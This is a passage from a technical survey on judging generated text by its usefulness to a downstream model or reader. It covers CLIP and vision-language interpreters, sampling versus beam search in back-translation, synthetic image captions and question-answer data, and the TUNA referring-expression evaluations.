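Ilinykh's list of publications includes no direct sequel up to 2026. The closest paper, written with Simon Dobnik in 2025, has a title about diversity gaps in image captioning and how they change with the scoring model. Other researchers have worked on classifying images, including images of these 200 bird species, from written descriptions, and their results are relevant to choosing a suitable interpreter.

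Most of them use CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that scores how similar an image and a text are. To classify a photograph, one writes a text for each class and picks the class whose text scores highest. CLIP was trained on a huge range of text from the web, so it should be less tied to one style than Noble and Ilinykh's interpreter, but it has a different weakness.

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested CLIP on the same bird dataset. Its accuracy was 51.28% with only the species names, 52.47% with added descriptive phrases written by the language model GPT-3, and 52.38% with random words and strings of characters added instead. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 58.56% with the GPT-3 phrases and 58.57% with the random text. Most of the gain seems to come from averaging over several versions of a prompt, whatever they contain, so using CLIP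 in this way to compare two description generators would reveal almost nothing about the descriptions.

These prompts all included the name of the class. Xue, Han and colleagues (2025) removed it in *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees*. Averaged over three datasets and three versions of the model, CLIP was right 78.24% of the time with names alone and 24.31% with descriptions alone. Replacing the right class with a wrong one ("car" for "bird") lowered the similarity score by 5.91 on average, while replacing a fitting detail with an absurd one, such as blue wheels on a bird, lowered it by only 0.23. CLIP did better with local details when it compared the text with random crops of the photograph, which suggests that the information is partly there but that a score for the whole image obscures it.

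*If CLIP Could Talk* (2024) reports on 23 cases, across CLIP and similar models, where informative descriptions could plausibly account for a gain in accuracy. Informative descriptions alone improved accuracy in 19 of them, but in 16 of the 23, descriptions that add no information, such as a remark that the photograph attracted someone's attention, also gave a considerable boost. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024) finds that content helps if one selects the descriptions using feedback from the model that will interpret them. This complicates evaluation, because a description that suits one model's internal representation may not suit another model or a person.

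CLIP's vocabulary is also a limit. A scientific name is the most informative text possible for a biologist, but CLIP can barely use it. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports that CLIP gets 3% right from the names on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs labelled with scientific names. Replacing each name with visual words chosen from a few example images raises this to 7.25%, even though the pool of about 600 words was mostly meant for describing people.

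Newer vision-language models, which can follow written instructions about an image, are a more natural choice of interpreter because they handle ordinary English in many styles. Atabuzzaman, Zhang and Thomas (2025), in *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models*, tested several of them on the same 200 bird species, with five photographs per species. In one version of their method, the model gets a photograph and five descriptions and picks the best match. It then compares the winner with four new descriptions, and repeats this until it has covered all 200, which takes 50 rounds. They tested this version both with and without species names in the descriptions.

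While preparing the test, they also found that existing descriptions, mostly written by language models, often mention features the photographs don't show or leave out the ones that matter. An earlier description of the crested auklet listed a reddish-orange bill with yellow tips, white plumes and black claws. Theirs lists a bright orange beak with a white stripe near the base, a tuft of feathers on the head, and a white eye with a black pupil.

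An interpreter like this would depend much less on caption style, and it could probably make use of a true but clumsy sentence that Noble and Ilinykh's network could not. But a large model may already recognise a crested auklet from its training. It could then use that training to match the photograph to a poor description, and the description would get credit for information it doesn't contain. Noble and Ilinykh raise a smaller version of this worry about their own interpreter, since BERT may have learned facts about birds. Their network was too limited to name the unseen species by itself, so any success it had with them came largely from the text.

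## Synthetic sentences and captions used as training data

The interpreter in the bird experiment received one description of each new species, after it had finished training. Developers also add generated text to another model's training data, on a much larger scale. The interpreter is then the model that trains on the text, and the text's score is how well that model performs afterwards. To compare two decoding methods, researchers generate a training set with each, train the same kind of model on each set, and give both models the same test. Each method requires a full training run, but it is less of a concern that the interpreter already knew the answers, because the two models differ only in the text they trained on.

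### Back-translation

A translation system learns from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages. Such pairs are scarce for most languages, while text in a single language is plentiful. Back-translation, which Rico Sennrich and colleagues brought to neural translation in 2016, turns single-language text into pairs. To build an English-to-German system, a developer would:

1. train a reverse system, from German to English, on the real pairs;
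2. collect a lot of ordinary German text and translate it into English with the reverse system;
3. pair each synthetic English sentence with its German original and add these pairs to the real ones;
4. train the English-to-German system on everything.

People wrote the German half of every synthetic pair, so the final system still learns to produce natural German. The reverse system's mistakes end up in the English half, which the final system only takes as input.

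Researchers using back-translation usually generated synthetic sentences with beam search, assuming that the most accurate sentences would be the most useful. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* with 5.2 million real English–German pairs and 24 million synthetic ones. They compared greedy search, beam search with a width of five, sampling from the ten most probable words, and sampling from all words. They also tried adding noise to the beam search output by deleting a tenth of the words, replacing another tenth with a filler token, and moving words up to three places.

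They also measured how natural the synthetic English was by training a simple language model on human-written English and computing its perplexity on each kind of synthetic text. The last column gives the final system's BLEU score (0 to 100), averaged over the news test sets for 2013 to 2017.

| Synthetic English | Perplexity | Final system's BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None, real pairs only | 75 (human text) | 31.00 |
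| Beam search | 72 | 31.78 |
| Greedy search | not reported | 31.96 |
| Sampling from the top 10 words | 87 | 32.94 |
| Sampling from all words | 500 | 33.51 |
| Beam search plus noise | 2,824 | 33.43 |

Beam search produced the text closest to human English in perplexity, but training on it improved the final system least, by 0.8 points. Text from unrestricted sampling had a perplexity of about 500, roughly seven times that of the beam search text, and improved the system by 2.5 points. Sampling beat beam search on all five test sets, by 1.0 to 2.7 points. The perplexities come from a reverse system trained on only 640,000 pairs. The main experiment used a better reverse system, so its sampled text was probably somewhat less odd than a perplexity of 500 suggests.

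The evidence that sampled sentences are less accurate comes from reading examples. In one, the German sentence states that competing ideas of fairness underlie more than the political debate. The sampled English opens with "Mr President", which has no counterpart in the German and probably comes from the European Parliament proceedings in the training data. The beam search version has no such addition, but it reverses the meaning by saying that the ideas of fairness rest on the debate.

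### Why less accurate sentences can help

A system that translates from English has to handle the many ways people word the same thought. Suppose that, for a certain German adjective, English writers would use "competing" 50% of the time, "conflicting" 30% and "contradictory" 20%. Beam search tends to pick "competing" whenever the context leaves the choice open, so the final system sees very few synthetic examples that pair "conflicting" with that adjective and has to learn the pairing from the real sentence pairs. Sampling produces all three words in roughly the right proportions.

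Graça, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation*, put this argument into mathematical form. Let $y$ be a sentence in the language of the final output and $x$ a possible translation of it into the input language. Training on synthetic pairs minimises

$$L = -\sum_{y} \hat{p}(y)\, \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{x} q(x \mid y)\, \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\hat{p}(y)$ is the share of the collected text that is $y$, $|y|$ is the length of $y$, $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the final system gives to $y$ given $x$, and $q(x \mid y)$ is the probability that the reverse system generates $x$ from $y$. If $q$ matched the way people translate, this would be as good as having unlimited human translations. Beam search sets $q$ to 1 for one sentence and 0 for all others. Unrestricted sampling uses the reverse system's own probabilities as $q$, so it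 should work better if those probabilities are close to the way people translate.

This also explains why BLEU, which favours the most typical wording, is a poor guide here. Training benefits from the whole spread of wordings.

Edunov, Ott and colleagues found that the final system's perplexity on beam search pairs fell below 2 after five passes through the data, so it could predict the German easily and had little left to learn from those pairs. Sampled pairs stayed harder to predict. Showing the system the real pairs more often helped a lot with beam search data but was unnecessary with sampled data.

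Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, argued for a competing explanation of at least some of the gain, which is that noise mainly marks a sentence as synthetic, so the final system can treat synthetic and real input differently. They put a special token before each synthetic sentence and left the beam search output clean, which beat noised back-translation for English to Romanian and matched it for English to German. Since the token adds no diversity, diversity cannot be the main reason that noised text helps. It is less clear that marking explains the gain from sampling, which changes the wording in ways that resemble real variation. Marie, Rubino and Fujita (2020), in *Tagged Back-translation Revisited*, found that systems trained on a lot of back-translated data overfit the quirks of machine-translated text and may get much worse at translating text originally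 written in the input language, which is another reason to use the tag.

A reverse system's BLEU score can be a misleading guide to how useful its output is as training data. *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (Bogoychev and Sennrich, 2019) compares two reverse systems for a French-to-English translator, one about 3 BLEU points worse than the other, using synthetic French sampled from each. The two final systems performed almost the same, and the one trained on the worse reverse system's output had the higher BLEU on four of the six yearly test sets.

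### Unrestricted sampling and the low-data reversal

Sampling loses its advantage when the reverse system is bad enough. Edunov, Ott and colleagues repeated the experiment with random subsets of the real pairs. The reverse system's BLEU was 28.3 with all the pairs, 24.3 with 640,000 and 13.5 with 80,000. Sampling still did better than beam search with 640,000 pairs, but worse with 80,000. They argue that a system this poor already makes so many errors that the extra errors from sampling do more harm than the variety does good, while a model can still learn from the regular output of beam search.

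Graça and colleagues think unrestricted sampling is flawed even with plenty of data, because the probabilities it draws from are wrong. Developers of translation systems commonly use label smoothing, which trains the model to put most of its probability on the correct next word and spread the rest evenly over the whole vocabulary. This makes the model less overconfident and does no harm in beam search, which only considers the top candidates. But sampling can draw any word, and Graça and colleagues found that label smoothing moved about 7% of the probability to words outside the top 100. If 7% of draws land there and the draws are independent, a 20-word sentence has a 77% chance of containing at least one such word. Systems trained without label smoothing also give unsuitable words too much probability, but to a lesser degree.

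In one example, the English sentence describes something as a long saga full of surprises. The sampled German translates this correctly, then continues with a much longer string about skepticism, fire, showers, palaces, golf and diesel. The versions from beam search and from more restricted sampling stop where they should.

Graça and colleagues tested the decoding methods with everything else held constant. They took 5.9 million real German–English sentence pairs, kept one million as pairs, and treated the rest as English text without translations. Because they still had the other sentences' human German, they could also train a system on it as an upper bound. The table gives the final systems' BLEU scores on three years of news.

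| Synthetic German | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 30.9 | 31.9 | 40.1 |
| Sampling from all words | 30.4 | 31.0 | 37.9 |
| The same, without label smoothing | 30.4 | 31.3 | 37.9 |
| Sampling from words with at least 10% probability | 31.1 | 32.1 | 39.8 |
| Human translations | 32.6 | 33.5 | 40.0 |

Unrestricted sampling scored lower than beam search in every case, by up to 2.2 points. Sampling only from words with at least 10% probability matched beam search. In a second experiment with separately collected news text, sampling scored slightly higher than beam search for English to German, the direction Edunov, Ott and colleagues had studied, but much lower on one German-to-English test set. The large advantage for sampling reported in 2018 therefore doesn't hold in every setup. Graça and colleagues used less synthetic text (4 to 5 million sentences against 24 million)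 and a smaller model, and either difference may matter.

One result in this experiment does not fit the mathematical argument well. Without label smoothing, the sampled German nearly matched human German in how varied the word translations were (an entropy of 2.93 against 2.91) and how hard the sentence pairs were to learn (a perplexity of 5.17 against 5.18). Beam search text was much more regular than human text on both measures, yet it produced the better final system. Matching human text on these measures was not enough, presumably because translations can be as varied as human ones and still be wrong.

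*Exploring Diversity in Back Translation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Burchell, Birch and Heafield, 2022) returns to languages with little data and narrows the cases where the low-data reversal holds. The experiments used 202,000 real pairs for Turkish and English and about four million for Icelandic and English. Burchell and colleagues generated three translations of each of three million sentences with each decoding method, and nucleus sampling with $p = 0.95$ nearly always gave the best final system. Its average gain over real pairs alone was 2.88 BLEU points. Beam search with one translation per sentence, and so a third as much synthetic text, gained 2.24. Both kinds of sampling also often beat beam search on nine million different sentences, which is a fairer comparison.

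Unrestricted sampling did almost as well as nucleus sampling. Burchell and colleagues measured diversity by computing BLEU between the three translations of the same sentence and subtracting it from 100. For the synthetic Turkish, beam search scored 38, nucleus sampling 83 and unrestricted sampling 87. The unrestricted text also had 5.6 million distinct words, many of them invented, compared with 3.4 million for nucleus sampling. Past a certain point, higher diversity scores mostly reflected more invented words.

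Together, these experiments suggest that the reversal at 80,000 pairs comes from the improbable words that unrestricted sampling allows, and that a method that excludes those words can keep the benefit of variety with much less real data. This explanation is plausible but not established, because none of the experiments used nucleus sampling at 80,000 pairs, and 202,000 pairs of Turkish are not directly comparable with a subset of German.

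Burchell and colleagues also tried to find out whether variety in words or in sentence structure matters more. They fine-tuned reverse systems to prefer particular sentence structures. The resulting text had varied grammar but less varied vocabulary, and the final systems trained on this text did worse. They conclude that variety in words is probably more important, but they leave this as a hypothesis because the two kinds of variety rise and fall together in ordinary sampled text.

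### What human judges preferred

All of these final systems were scored with BLEU, apart from some COMET scores in the Turkish and Icelandic study. This weakens the experiments, because they use BLEU, an intrinsic metric that is itself in question, to show that another intrinsic measure is misleading. BLEU at least measures the final system's output here and not the synthetic text, but it still does so by comparison with references.

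BLEU also has a specific flaw for back-translation. Translation test sets of that period contained some pairs where a translator produced the reference from an original input, and others where a translator produced the input from an original reference. Translated text, which researchers call translationese, tends to be simpler and more standardised than original text. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, showed that back-translation raised BLEU by 5.7 to 10.1 points on pairs with translated input. It mostly lowered BLEU on pairs with original input, which is what users normally have. They then asked professional translators to rate the same outputs from 1 to 100, and normalised each translator's ratings so that 0 is that person's average.

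| Original input | BLEU without | BLEU with back-translation | Human rating without | Human rating with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 33.7 | 32.3 | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| German to English | 40.3 | 38.6 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| English to Russian | 31.3 | 31.9 | −0.66 | −0.35 |
| Russian to English | 43.8 | 41.2 | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The translators preferred the output of systems trained with back-translation in all four directions, including the three where BLEU fell. At the 2018 WMT contest, the English-to-German entry built with sampled back-translation ranked sixth by BLEU and first in the human evaluation. BERTScore, tested on English to German, did no better than BLEU at detecting the improvement.

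Edunov and colleagues traced the disagreement to the references. When the input is original text, the reference is translationese, and the outputs of systems with and without back-translation resemble translationese about equally. Back-translation makes the output more like text a native speaker would write, but BLEU doesn't reward this when it is computed against such references. Native speakers compared pairs of English-to-German outputs without seeing the input, and they found the back-translation system more fluent in 50 cases and the other system more fluent in 33. Edunov and colleagues recommend reporting a language model's perplexity on the output alongside BLEU. This kind of measure agreed with human judges on the final translations, although it was misleading when applied to synthetic input text.

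Bogoychev and Sennrich found a plainer conflict between BLEU and human ratings. They compared back-translation with forward translation, which puts machine output on the target side of the synthetic pairs. On French text written by French speakers, forward translation had the best BLEU on most test sets, and back-translation scored below the baseline on all of them. Four native English speakers rated the same systems from 1 to 5. Average fluency was 4.05 for back-translation, 3.87 for the baseline and 3.60 for forward translation, while ratings of meaning were too close to separate. The raters did not agree very well on fluency, so the exact gaps are less reliable than the order, which was the same on both kinds of test sentence.

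These ratings are good evidence for back-translation, but they don't show which decoding method is best for it. The raters compared systems with and without synthetic data; they did not compare sampled with beam search training data. Sampling's 1.7-point lead over beam search was measured in BLEU on test sets that mixed both kinds of pair.

### BLIP's captions

Good image captions are also scarce. Anyone can collect hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, but many of the captions barely describe the picture. In one example from *BLIP* (Li, Li et al., 2022), a photograph's web caption is "from bridge near my house", while the paper's captioning model wrote that a flock of birds is flying over a lake at sunset.

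BLIP, a vision-language model from Salesforce, was trained partly on generated captions. Li and colleagues first trained a model on 14 million images, most of them with web captions. They then fine-tuned two copies on the COCO captions, one as a captioner that writes a new caption for each web image, and one as a filter that discards any caption, human or synthetic, that does not seem to match its image. Finally, they trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data.

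The captioner generated captions separately with beam search and with nucleus sampling ($p = 0.9$). The filter rejected 19% of the beam search captions and 25% of the nucleus captions, so nucleus sampling was noisier by this measure. The model trained on the nucleus captions nevertheless did better on every reported metric.

| Test of the newly trained model | Web captions only | Beam search | Nucleus sampling |
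|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, finding the caption for an image (%) | 78.4 | 79.6 | 80.6 |
| COCO, finding the image for a caption (%) | 60.7 | 61.9 | 63.1 |
| Flickr, finding the caption for an image (%) | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.8 |
| Flickr, finding the image for a caption (%) | 82.1 | 83.1 | 84.9 |
| COCO captioning, BLEU-4 | 38.0 | 38.4 | 38.6 |
| COCO captioning, CIDEr | 127.8 | 128.9 | 129.7 |
| NoCaps captioning, CIDEr | 102.2 | 103.5 | 105.1 |
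| NoCaps captioning, SPICE | 13.9 | 14.2 | 14.4 |

(Captioning papers often print CIDEr multiplied by 100. NoCaps is a test set with many objects that COCO lacks.)

Nucleus sampling is ahead of beam search by only 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points on the four retrieval tests and 0.2 points on BLEU-4. But it roughly doubled the improvement that beam search gave over using no synthetic captions. The table has no figures for the variation between training runs. All eight measures come from the same two models, so nucleus sampling's lead on all eight is weaker evidence than it looks. Four of the eight are overlap metrics on the new model's own captions, so the retrieval tests are better evidence.

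Li and colleagues suggest that captions from nucleus sampling contain more new information, while beam search tends to write safe captions that are already common in the data. In an extreme case of safe captioning, one generator wrote the same stock sentence for every bird.

The noise figures come from a filter model and depend heavily on how that model was trained. When the captioner and the filter shared most of their parameters, the filter rejected only 8% of the nucleus captions, and the final model was worse on all eight measures. A filter that is nearly the same network as the captioner is probably less able to detect the captioner's mistakes. Before the final training, the filter removed the captions it classified as noisy, so the experiment supports sampling widely and then discarding the bad captions. It doesn't test what would happen if the 25% classified as noisy had stayed in.

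### Better captions for one task, worse for another

Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, compared captioning models instead of decoding methods. They wanted to know whether the captioner with the best CIDEr score is the one to choose when generating captions to train a vision model.

They took 128 million images from the web and captioned all of them with each of five models. Two were versions of BLIP2 and two were versions of CoCa, a captioning model from another group. In each pair, one version was trained only on web data and the other was then fine-tuned on COCO captions, which is the standard way to raise CIDEr. The fifth was BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP2, used only in a fine-tuned version. For each set of captions they trained a new CLIP model from scratch, with the same images, architecture and amount of computation. They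 then tested it on ImageNet, where the model picks the right one of 1,000 category names for a photograph, and on Flickr retrieval, where it matches photographs with sentences that describe them.

| Captioner | CIDEr on NoCaps | Distinct three-word sequences (millions) | ImageNet accuracy | Flickr retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, fine-tuned | 113.2 | 2.82 | 20.7% | 0.498 |
| BLIP2 | 80.6 | 2.72 | 28.1% | 0.507 |
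| BLIP2, fine-tuned | 119.7 | 1.97 | 22.7% | 0.549 |
| CoCa | 0.354 | 4.45 | 32.1% | 0.395 |
| CoCa, fine-tuned | 106.5 | 1.81 | 25.2% | 0.542 |

The original CoCa's CIDEr of 0.354 is probably on a scale 100 times smaller than the others, which would make it about 35. It is the lowest score either way.

Fine-tuning BLIP2 raised its CIDEr score from 80.6 to 119.7. When CLIP was trained on captions from the fine-tuned model instead of the original, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 28.1% to 22.7%, while its Flickr retrieval score rose from 0.507 to 0.549. Fine-tuning CoCa produced the same pattern, with larger changes. Across the five captioners, CIDEr's Spearman correlation, calculated from the published figures, is −0.9 with ImageNet accuracy and 0.7 with Flickr retrieval. Five systems is a very small sample, but choosing by CIDEr would have picked the best captioner for Flickr retrieval and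 the second worst for ImageNet.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes the captions less diverse, because both fine-tuned models produced fewer distinct three-word sequences than their originals. This could explain why ImageNet accuracy fell after each model was fine-tuned, but it doesn't explain all the results. The fine-tuned BLIP produced slightly more distinct sequences than the original BLIP2, yet had the lowest ImageNet accuracy of all.

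In the sample captions in the paper's appendix, fine-tuning on COCO tends to replace specific names with descriptions of what is in the image and where. For a photograph of a car, the original BLIP2 wrote "2002 mercedes-benz c-class for sale", and the fine-tuned version wrote that a blue Mercedes is parked in a lot next to yellow cars. For trays of sweets, the original CoCa wrote "baklava, sweets, pastries", and the fine-tuned version wrote that there are trays full of different types of food. For an empty racetrack, the original CoCa named a circuit in Texas, and the fine-tuned version described a red and white pole.

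ImageNet tests whether a model connects pictures with names, and many of its 1,000 categories are quite specific, so a caption helps if it contains the word "baklava" but not if it only mentions types of food. Flickr sentences, like COCO's, are people's descriptions of scenes, so a model matching them gains more from captions about colours, positions and actions. Which captions are better for training depends on the trained model's task, which a score computed from the captions alone cannot take into account. CIDEr agrees with Flickr retrieval here because its references and the Flickr sentences are the same kind of text.

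The more specific captions are also wrong more often. For an aerial photograph of a house, the original BLIP2 made up a street address in Palm Beach that differs from the one in the web caption.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried CLIP-S, a metric that needs no reference captions and uses a trained CLIP model to score how similar a caption is to its image. It predicted ImageNet accuracy much better than CIDEr did, with a correlation of 0.9 across the five captioners by the same calculation, but its correlation with Flickr retrieval was −0.3. Neither metric predicted both results, though CLIP-S also has the advantage of scoring captions with the same kind of model that is trained on them.

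### How much noise is worth it

Nguyen and colleagues varied the randomness directly by sampling from the 50 most probable words at different temperatures. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the likeliest words, and one above 1 spreads it more evenly. CLIP models trained on BLIP2 captions reached an ImageNet accuracy of 21.2% at a temperature of 0.5, 28.1% at 0.75, 28.0% at 1.0 and 25.1% at 1.5. Captions that were too predictable lowered accuracy about as much as fine-tuning did, and too much randomness also lowered it. Changing the temperature did little for the fine-tuned BLIP2, whose best result was 23.4%, and could not restore the names that fine-tuning had removed.

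The original web captions are more varied than any captioner's output but much noisier. Training on all of them gave an ImageNet accuracy of 17.6%. Keeping only the 30% that best matched their images raised this to 27.3% by removing noise, but it also removed 70% of the images and a lot of vocabulary. The best result, 31.7%, came from keeping those web captions, using BLIP2 captions for the other images, and dropping the synthetic captions below the same similarity threshold. For retrieval, however, using BLIP2 captions for all images worked best, with a score of 41.7 against 38.0 for the mixture.

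The balance also shifts with the amount of data. With 128 million images, using BLIP2 captions for everything worked slightly better on ImageNet than using filtered web captions (28.1% against 27.3%), but with 1.28 billion images it worked much worse (48.7% against 57.8%). Nguyen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. As images are added, a captioner's vocabulary grows more slowly than the web's, so the lack of variety starts to matter, and at that scale the choice of images also becomes more important than the text. Similarly, the regular text that beam search produces in back-translation was good enough in the smallest experiments but fell behind in the larger ones, although there the reason had more to do with the quality of the generator.

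### Question–answer pairs

Shakeri, dos Santos and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems*, found the same contrast between decoding methods with a third kind of text, question-answer pairs. They wanted a model that finds the answer to a question in a passage, but they had human-written training questions only for Wikipedia passages (the SQuAD dataset). They fine-tuned a generator on SQuAD to write a question about a passage and then its answer, ran it on 100,000 new passages, and trained a BERT model, the interpreter, on the result.

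The generator produced five question–answer pairs per passage, using either beam search or sampling restricted to the 20 most probable words and then to the nucleus within them. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, BERT gave exactly the right answer 44.7% of the time after training on SQuAD alone, 49.7% after training on the beam search pairs, and 52.2% after training on the sampled pairs. The beam search pairs tended to be small variations on one question about the same few phrases, so most of each passage went unused.

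The gap between beam search and sampling almost vanished when Shakeri and colleagues added the human-written SQuAD pairs to the training data. Beam search gave 50.0% exact answers and sampling 49.7%, and on a score that gives partial credit they reached 64.1 and 64.5. The human questions may have supplied the variety that the beam search pairs lacked. Sampling did better again, with 52.0% exact answers, when the generator wrote ten pairs per passage and kept the five it scored as most probable.

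Choosing by probability can lower performance, however. Keeping the five most probable of 20 pairs per passage gave 51.9% with SQuAD and 51.1% without it, compared with 52.6% for the best of ten without SQuAD. Shakeri and colleagues suggest that the top five out of many are too similar to one another. With enough samples, selecting the most probable would be equivalent to a slower beam search.

Shakeri and colleagues' best generator samples a question, then produces the answer by greedy search given that question. This may be the paper's most useful idea for someone designing synthetic data. Many different questions are reasonable, so sampling them adds helpful variety, but an answer is either right or wrong, and randomness there would mostly cause errors. They had chosen the generator's base model by BLEU alone, picking BART, whose questions scored 21.3, over GPT-2, whose questions scored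 18.3.

### Diversity in synthetic text since 2025

Language models now write much of the synthetic text that developers use for training, and it is still less varied than human writing. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) measured this with Self-BLEU, which scores each response in a collection using all the others as references, so a high score means the texts repeat one another. On a scale of 100 minus Self-BLEU, where higher means more varied, human-written responses scored 89.2 and synthetic ones 79.6. Small, medium and large models did not differ significantly, so using a larger generator does not seem to increase variety. BLEU was designed for a different purpose, but it is probably better suited to this one, because the aim here is to measure overlap between texts.

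*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) tests whether such a measure predicts the performance of a model trained on the text. A strong model wrote synthetic problems based on anywhere from 0.1% to 10% of the original training problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, plus a reference set based on all of them. The researchers then fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on each set. Their diversity score correlated with the fine-tuned model's results on the real test, so it could be used to spot a poor training set before training. However, the sets differed by design in how many original problems they were based on, which makes this an easier case than choosing between a varied set with errors and a uniform set without them.

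Filtering for diversity also leaves less text to train on. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes a method that rejects generated ideas too similar to earlier ones, and tests it by training a text classifier on the output. On writing topics, with one way of defining the categories, the classifier scored slightly higher with filtered text than with unfiltered text, using a quarter of the examples (14.2% with 90 examples against 13.2% with 356). With freer categories, filtered text did far worse (3.6% with 196 examples against 15.0% with 732). In the education domain, relaxing the similarity threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 was enough to fix the shortage of examples. Each classifier was tested on only a few dozen to a couple of hundred held-out examples, so single percentages mean little, but it seems sensible to set the threshold separately for each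 subject, based on how well the trained model performs.

Results with plain text also depend on the task, as Nguyen and colleagues saw with captions. *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared language models trained on texts that covered the same topics and knowledge but differed in how varied their words and sentence structure were. Training on the less varied text did not harm transfer performance, but it made the models worse at zero-shot tests, in which a model handles a task without any further training on it.

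## Descriptions that pick out an object

Referring expression generation is the task of describing an object so that a listener can find it among others. It is one of the simplest tasks for comparing resemblance with usefulness, because the listener either picks the right object or doesn't.

### Fifteen systems and thirty listeners

Belz and Gatt (2008), in *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation*, used both intrinsic and extrinsic measures to score 15 systems that six teams had entered in a 2007 competition. This is the only study in Reiter's review of BLEU that compared system averages with how well people did a task. Each test item showed seven pictures, either of furniture or of people, and the system had to describe one of them, the target. The material came from the TUNA corpus, a collection of descriptions that people had typed for such pictures.

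The systems chose only which properties to mention. For a small blue fan facing left, the human writer might have mentioned the type, colour and direction. A fixed template turned each system's choice into English, so differences in phrasing could not affect the results.

Belz and Gatt measured resemblance to the human descriptions in two ways. The first compares sets of properties. The Dice coefficient is

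$$\text{Dice}(A, B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

where $A$ is the system's set and $B$ the human one. If the human mentioned fan, blue and left, and the system chose fan, blue and small, Dice is 4/6, or 0.67. MASI, the other set measure, is stricter when neither set contains the other, and gives this pair 0.17. The second way compares the word strings, using BLEU, a variant called NIST that gives more weight to rare word sequences, two versions of ROUGE, and two versions of edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other.

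For the task measures, 30 staff members at the University of Brighton read descriptions on a laptop and clicked on the picture they thought each one described. In the first experiment, the description and pictures appeared together, so the time to click included both reading and searching. In the second, participants read the description first and then called up the pictures, which gave separate reading and identification times. Each system was tested in 150 trials per experiment.

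The table shows how the scores from the second experiment correlate across the 15 systems. A good similarity metric should have strong negative correlations here, since better descriptions ought to mean less time and fewer errors. (Edit distance is the exception, because lower is better.)

| | Reading time | Identification time | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.39 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| NIST | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
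| ROUGE-2 | 0.05 | −0.33 | −0.36 |
| Edit distance | −0.30 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Dice | 0.12 | −0.28 | −0.39 |
| MASI | 0.23 | −0.17 | −0.29 |

The only statistically significant correlation between a similarity metric and task performance was between NIST and reading time, but people took longer to read descriptions from systems with better NIST scores. The similarity metrics correlated well with each other (0.89 between BLEU and Dice), as did reading and identification times (0.80).

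Two systems from the same team show how poorly the metrics predicted speed. One had the highest BLEU score, 0.52, and the other had the lowest, 0.17. People took 2,189 milliseconds to find the target with the first and 2,182 with the second, the slowest times of the 15 systems.

The second of these always gave the shortest description that identified the target. Across the 15 systems, the more often a system did this, the longer people took to find the target (a correlation of 0.56), although linguists have long treated brevity as a virtue in descriptions. Gatt and Belz, in *Attribute Selection for Referring Expression Generation*, a fuller account of the same experiment, suggest that the shortest descriptions often leave out the type of object because it rarely rules anything out. People seem to search faster for "the blue fan" than for "the blue one". Gatt and Belz also found that systems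 trained on the human descriptions had much higher Dice scores than the others (0.70 against 0.56), but training had no significant effect on reading or identification time.

### What 15 systems can show

With 15 systems, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, an experiment of this size would detect it only about half the time. A non-significant result therefore does not show that there is no correlation.

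The rough 95% interval for the correlation between BLEU and identification time runs from −0.48 to 0.54, which rules out a correlation as strong as Reiter's minimum of 0.70 in the useful direction. For Dice and error rate, the interval runs from −0.75 to 0.15, so a correlation that strong remains possible. The real intervals are wider, because eight of the 15 systems were variations on two basic designs and so were not independent.

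The narrow range of quality is also a problem. Every system chose properties that fitted only the target, so any careful reader could find the right picture. Participants clicked on the wrong one in 1.3% to 7.3% of trials, or 2 to 11 times out of 150, and the differences between systems were not significant. No metric can predict differences that are mostly noise. Reading and identification times did differ significantly, so the results are better evidence of how easy the descriptions were to use than of whether they worked.

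Belz and Gatt call the result unambiguous, which is too strong a claim for 15 related systems. They conclude more cautiously, and fairly, that a generated text's resemblance to human text may be completely unrelated to its effect on task performance.

### Two more competitions

The organisers ran the competition twice more, with fewer systems in the listening and reading experiments each time. In *The TUNA Challenge 2008* (Gatt, Belz and Kow, 2008), 24 people used descriptions from ten systems, which now had to write the words as well as choose the properties. The report does not correlate the similarity scores with the task scores. The Spearman correlations for BLEU, calculated from the published averages, are 0.13 with reading speed, 0.47 with identification speed and 0.63 with accuracy. None is significant with ten systems (the threshold is about 0.65), but the correlation with accuracy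 is much higher than the near-zero figure for BLEU the year before.

The wider range of quality is a likely reason. Error rates in 2008 ran from 4% to 22.5%, and the system with the most errors also had the second-lowest BLEU. BLEU may identify badly worded descriptions but be unable to rank descriptions that all work, which would fit Reiter's advice to use it only to weed out bad ideas.

*The TUNA-REG Challenge 2009* (Gatt, Belz and Kow, 2009) reports on the last competition, which compared six systems. This time 16 participants heard each description from a synthetic voice while looking at the pictures. Again, no automatic metric correlated significantly with speed or accuracy, and BLEU's correlation with accuracy was 0.49. With six systems, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.81 to be significant, so even the correlation of −0.79 between identification time and the share of descriptions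 that exactly matched a human one was not significant.

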